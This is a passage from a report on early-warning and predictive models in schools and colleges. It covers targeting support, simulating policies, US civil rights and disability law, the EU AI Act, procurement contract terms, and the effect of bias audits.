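A college can also avoid choosing the wrong students by helping everyone. Reminding every student at CUNY would have produced the whole gain, compared with about three-quarters from the best way of reminding half. Athey and colleagues found no sign that reminders put any students off filing. Texts cost so little that targeting makes sense mainly if the college has something more expensive to offer students who don't file after being texted. For instance, it could text everyone in March and have advisers call those who still haven't filed in May.

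Universal help labels no one and has no false alarms or misses, but it can still widen a gap. If the college in the first example could advise all 400 of its students, it would add 23 graduates, about 10 underserved and 13 better-served. The gap would grow from 36 points to nearly 38, slightly more than under the effectiveness rule, because more of the better-served students are in the groups that advising helps. Some kinds of help also can't be universal. Spreading the half-time staff member from the ninth-grade trial over all four grades would leave each student with a quarter as much of that person's time.

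How much help to provide is also a choice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* points out that an agency may achieve more by adding resources than by using a model to allocate existing ones, and that a model can make cost-cutting look legitimate. Wisconsin adopted DEWS after its education department failed to get money for struggling districts, and more accurate predictions couldn't have replaced that money.

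### Simulating a rule before using it

A newer kind of tool lets a college try out a rule on past records before applying it to students. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, mentioned earlier for its work on disability, uses 32,593 enrollments at the Open University. Its rule flags any student who hasn't used the course website for seven days and assumes that support lasts two weeks. The simulation works like this:

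1. A model estimates each student's chance of withdrawing in each week, partly from how recently she was active.
2. The tool multiplies her weekly chances of staying to get her chance of still being enrolled later in the course.
3. It finds the weeks in which the rule would have triggered support, and lowers her risk in those weeks.
4. It recalculates everyone's chances and compares the results by gender and disability.

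For example, a student with a 2 percent risk of withdrawing each week has a 69.5 percent chance of staying enrolled for 18 weeks. If support cuts that risk by a fifth for two weeks, her chance rises to 70.1 percent. In the reported run, the rule changed the gaps between groups by only about 0.05 percentage points.

The analyst chooses the size of the cut in step 3. The rule raises retention in the simulation because the analyst has assumed that help lowers risk, as the paper makes clear. The tool can still show which students a rule would reach and when, which is useful if the rule rarely triggers for a group that often drops out. But if the assumed effect is the same for everyone, the simulation can't show that some students benefit more than others. To show that, the college would have to enter effects measured in a trial for each level of risk and each kind of help.

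## What do law and procurement require of schools?

No federal law in the United States requires a school to test an early warning system before relying on it. Federal law does forbid discrimination, but in 2026 the Education Department narrowed what it treats as racial discrimination. The European Union will require developers of many educational models to test them for bias starting in December 2027.

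### Race: intent and effect

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money, which includes public schools and nearly all colleges. A school violates it by treating students differently because of their race. For decades the Education Department's regulations also covered disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that doesn't mention race harms one racial group more than others without good reason.

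Suppose a college refuses scholarships to students flagged by a race-blind model, and the model flags 36 percent of the capable students in one racial group and 6 percent in another. Until July 2026, a rejected student could complain to the US Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights. The college would then have had to show that its policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative was available, according to *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Nixon Peabody. A college that had never tested its model would have struggled to show either.

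The U.S. Department of Education removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on July 24, 2026. *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (U.S. Department of Education, 2026) gives reasons that include the original meaning of Title VI, constitutional concerns and the cost to schools of complying. The Justice Department had made the same change to its own regulations in December 2025. In a press release, the Department of Education argued that the old rules let demographic data alone prove a violation. This is an overstatement, because a school could justify its policy. Catherine Lhamon, who ran the department's Office for Civil Rights under Presidents Obama and Biden, told Walsh and Sawchuk (2026), in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, that the office sometimes found no unjustified impact.

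In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals, including students, can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations, so enforcement depended on the government.

| Claim | Can the Education Department act? | Can a student sue? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional discrimination by race | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal effect by race | Not since July 2026 | Not under Title VI |
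| Intentional discrimination by disability | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal of a reasonable adjustment for a disability | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal effect by disability | Yes, since the 2026 rule changed only Title VI | Courts disagree |

Nixon Peabody expected legal challenges to the rule, partly because the department issued it without inviting public comment. Ray Li, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund who used to work in the Office for Civil Rights, told Walsh and Sawchuk that the old regulations influenced schools even when officials weren't enforcing them. He said this was because districts wrote their policies with disparate impact in mind.

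### What counts as intent when a model is involved

Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), proving intentional discrimination requires showing that officials chose a policy at least partly because it would hurt a group, not merely despite knowing that it would. A college that buys a race-blind model to save time, and keeps it after learning that its errors fall mostly on Black students, might therefore not be discriminating intentionally.

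The U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2024, gives 21 examples of complaints that could lead to an investigation. In one, a high school buys software that predicts dropout partly from students' race. It flags many Black and Hispanic students, and an assistant principal excludes flagged students from college visits because he thinks the visits would be a waste of time. In another, a school bases punishments on a risk score trained on its own past discipline records, in which Black students were punished more harshly. The principal tells parents to trust the score because the software isn't given anyone's race.

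For both examples, the guidance used a test of different treatment:

1. Did the school treat a student differently from a similar student of another race?
2. If so, did it have a legitimate reason?
3. If it gave a reason, was that reason a pretext?

The dropout example would probably still violate Title VI, because race was an input and students lost an opportunity because of the flag. The discipline example is now harder to pursue, because the school gave students with the same score the same punishment, and the bias came from records that staff wrote years earlier. Parents would probably need evidence that the school knew why the scores differed and wanted that result.

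On December 3, 2026, the Education Department announced that it was rescinding 118 guidance documents. The AI guidance was among them, according to *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026). Education Secretary Linda McMahon wrote that the department would no longer rely on the documents as statements of its policy or enforcement position (Knott, 2026, *ED Rescinds "Outdated" Guidance Docs*). The AI guidance never had the force of law, so rescinding it did not change schools' legal duties. But schools and parents no longer have an official explanation of how those duties apply to a risk score.

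The department has also adopted a priority on AI in education, but it only affects grants. The secretary can attach it to existing grant competitions, and it isn't a regulation or a mandate (Bailey, 2026, *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*).

### Limits on using race

Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on admissions, a college can't safely give an admissions model its applicants' race. Using race to decide which students to offer support is also risky. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told García Mathewson that a government body's use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropout may well be a compelling interest, but Wisconsin would have had trouble showing that its model was narrowly tailored, because the high-risk label may not have helped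 students and a list based only on school and district data worked nearly as well.

The same rule limits fairness corrections. Separate thresholds by race were the most reliable correction in the comparison by Lamba and colleagues, but they would treat students with the same score differently because of race. A college in Virginia's position would face less legal risk if it collected better information about first-term students, or lowered the threshold for all of them because it has little data on them. Either change could reduce the bias without using race.

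Colleges can still collect data on race to check their models. Federal rules still require them to keep records that show whether they comply with Title VI. The law firm Nixon Peabody adds that data showing consistent use of neutral criteria may be a college's best defense against a claim of intentional discrimination.

But the federal government has become hostile to acting on such comparisons. The administration considers examining outcomes by race to be itself a form of discrimination, according to Ma (2026) in *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools*. Modan (2026) reports in *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* that one of the rescinded documents had explained that schools could investigate racial disparities without violating Title VI. Rescinding that assurance doesn't make such investigations illegal. A 2025 memo had gone further,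 declaring race off limits in "all other aspects of student, academic, and campus life", but a federal judge struck it down, Education Week reported.

The Office for Civil Rights now has fewer staff and prioritizes complaints that racial equity policies discriminate against white students, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). A college that reserves tutoring places for Black students is therefore more likely to face a federal investigation than one whose race-blind model overlooks them.

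### Disability law

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers schools that receive federal money, and Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local government, including public schools and colleges. Unlike Title VI, these laws sometimes require a school to treat a student differently. The 2024 guidance gives the example of a boy with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder who takes an adaptive test for a gifted program. The test rewards speed, and the school doesn't give him the extra time he is entitled to, so his score reflects his disability instead of his ability.

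A selective model could make the same mistake. If a scholarship score penalizes absences, the college might have to disregard absences caused by a student's medical treatment. Federal rules also bar public bodies from using eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary.

In special education, the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act forbids schools from using a single measure as the sole basis for deciding whether a child has a disability. One example in the guidance is a district that relies entirely on software to screen for speech disorders. The software flags children who are still learning English and misses some who do have a disorder. The district refuses to evaluate any child the software didn't flag unless the parents pay for a private diagnosis.

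In 2025, the Supreme Court made it easier to sue over such failures. It ruled in *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* that students don't have to prove that a school acted in bad faith or with gross misjudgment, which some lower courts had required.

### State laws

Several states still forbid unequal effects in education, including California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody. A 2003 Illinois civil rights act lets people sue state and local government over methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, color, national origin or gender. Under that act, a family could challenge a public school's race-blind model without the proof of intent that a Title VI suit requires.

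States have also begun to write laws about AI. EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025) lists among the month's main developments an executive order that President Trump signed against state AI laws he considered burdensome. The order criticized a 2024 Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that covered decisions about education. It asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave alone state rules on child safety and on governments' own purchase and use of AI. State rules on what schools buy are therefore less likely to be overridden than rules for AI companies in general.

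### The European Union's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. It lists four uses in education as high-risk:

- Deciding who gets into a school or college, or which one a student goes to
- Evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning
- Assessing what level of education a person should receive or can enter
- Detecting forbidden behavior during tests

Models for admission, grading and course placement clearly fall within this list. Early warning systems are harder to classify. One that forecasts grades and uses them to assign tutoring may count as evaluating learning outcomes, while one that predicts only whether a student will re-enroll may not. The Act also doesn't cover systems that just apply rules written entirely by people. A school's rule that flags everyone with 10 percent absence is therefore probably outside it, as is the Dutch agency's points score for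 student grants, despite the disparities that followed.

For a high-risk system, the developer must manage risks, examine the training data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate, the instructions must include how well the system performs for particular groups. Developers of education systems assess their own compliance with these requirements, without an outside auditor.

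Schools have duties too. They must:

- Follow the developer's instructions and assign trained staff to oversee the system
- Monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months
- Tell students when they use it to make decisions about them, or to help make them
- If they are public bodies, assess the effects on people's rights before first using it

A student whom a decision seriously harms can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

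A school that buys a system and then changes it to a high-risk use takes on the developer's duties, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. For example, a college that bought a retention model to decide whom advisers should call would have to meet those duties if it then used the scores to reject applicants.

These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but a new regulation postponed them:

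| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| February 2, 2025 | Ban on software that infers students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons |
| August 2, 2026 | Duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for education |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The EU AI Act's duties are largely unchanged, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU mostly gave itself more time. Public bodies may have even longer to comply for older systems, since the 2024 text gave them until August 2030 for systems already on the market.

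European data protection law already restricts decisions with serious effects that a computer makes alone, and generally gives those affected the right to have a person review them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organization receiving it relies on it heavily. The rule may therefore still apply when a university employee signs rejections that a vendor's score has in effect decided.

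### A British ruling on untested software

In Britain, public bodies, including state schools and universities, must consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes, and people with disabilities. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had violated this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court didn't find that the software was biased.

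The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of how it trained the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found that understandable but said it didn't release the police from their duty. A British university that buys a risk model from a secretive vendor would face the same problem. The American rules now work almost the opposite way, because a school that never checks its model for racial bias has no evidence of bad intent in its files.

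### What a contract can require

An American school can still get much of what European law requires by writing it into a contract. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), a policy proposal published in June, J.B. Branch recommends six steps for states and the Education Department:

1. Set statewide rules for buying AI.
2. Require an impact assessment for high-risk systems.
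3. Ban or strictly limit predictive policing and data from law enforcement in schools.
4. Encourage continued monitoring and plans for responding to incidents.
5. Create state programs that give districts technical help and hold vendors accountable.
6. Train superintendents and other senior administrators.

Before automating decisions, Canada's federal departments must complete an impact assessment, test their data for bias and give people a way to challenge the results. These rules don't cover schools, which are the provinces' responsibility. New York State's education commissioner went further on one technology in 2023, banning schools from buying or using facial recognition.

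For a predictive model, the cases described earlier suggest five contract terms:

| Term | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| The vendor hands over every raw score, and reports miss rates, false alarm rates and calibration by group | Researchers found Wisconsin's ranking problem by comparing stored scores with later graduations |
| The school can hire an outside auditor and publish the findings | Researchers in Ontario had to build a stand-in because the college couldn't inspect its own system |
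| The vendor first scores a past class whose results the school already knows | The school can see the errors before they affect anyone |
| The vendor gives notice before refitting the model | Refitting on students who received help can make their successors look safe |
| Students can see their scores, correct their records and ask a person to reconsider | Some Wisconsin students learned of their scores only from a reporter |

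In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents, or students once they turn 18 or enter college, inspect education records and ask a school to correct errors. A stored risk score probably counts as such a record. But the law is more useful for correcting a wrong absence count than for contesting a forecast the student thinks is unfair, so a scholarship program would need to add its own appeal process.

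Schools should require vendors by contract to report these rates, but should be careful about setting targets for them. A vendor could meet a target by shrinking the gap in false alarm rates while missing far more students who don't finish, as one of the Ontario corrections would have done.

Running the model on a past class shows which students it would have missed, but not whether using it would help. Measuring that requires a trial, whose size depends on the effect the school wants to detect. If a college randomly assigns students individually, detecting a drop in chronic absence from 14 to 10 percent takes about 1,100 students in each half of the trial, and detecting a rise in graduation from 70 to 72 percent takes about 8,200 in each half. (Both figures assume an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level.) Comparing effects between groups takes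 even more students. Few districts have that many in a grade, so states have good reason to organize purchases and trials together.

### Cost, bargaining power and trade secrets

If an audit costs $30,000 (a hypothetical figure), a small district might do better to spend the money on a part-time tutor. But ten districts using the same product could share the cost, and each would then need only a cheap check of the product's scores against its own students' results. The cost is also easier to justify when a score decides who gets a place or an award than when it prompts a phone call.

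Weak bargaining power is a more serious obstacle. Branch writes that many districts can't evaluate vendors' claims or negotiate contracts that protect them from bias, privacy breaches or dependence on one supplier. His examples include Los Angeles, where a startup under contract with the school district misused student data. A vendor may refuse to give a small district raw scores, and adjusting the outputs is a poor substitute because it can't add information the model lacks. A state could refuse to approve products whose vendors don't accept standard terms. The EU's approach avoids the negotiation because the developer's duties apply regardless of the contract.

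Vendors also object that audits would expose trade secrets, but most of the checks don't require the formula. The formula matters more when someone has to contest an individual score. Houston teachers sued their school district over evaluations based on a private company's secret calculations, which they couldn't verify. In 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim go forward, reasoning that the company could keep its secrets but the district might have to stop using the scores to fire people. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

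That reasoning may not apply to every student. The teachers had a legal interest in keeping their jobs, and enrolled public school students have a similar interest in their education, but an applicant to a selective college generally has no right to a place.

### Do audits change what institutions do?

The best evidence on the effect of public audits comes from outside education. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported in 2019 on three companies that an earlier audit had publicly named because their face-analysis software often misclassified darker-skinned women. All three released new versions within months, and their error rates for these women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit hadn't named still had error rates of 31 and 23 percent for the same group. The companies weren't chosen at random, but the contrast suggests that being named led companies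 to improve their software.

Requiring audits by law has worked less well. New York City employers that use certain automated hiring tools must publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and reported in 2024 that only 18 had posted one. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so outsiders can't tell which of them had to post an audit.

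In education, news coverage has had clearer effects than private analysis. Wisconsin's education department found the false alarm gap in its own analysis but kept showing schools the scores, and took them down only after The Markup reported the gap. The Dutch grant agency and Texas A&M also changed course after journalists' reports. All three cases became news, so they can't show how often private audits lead to unpublicized fixes, but they give districts a reason to insist on the right to publish audit findings.
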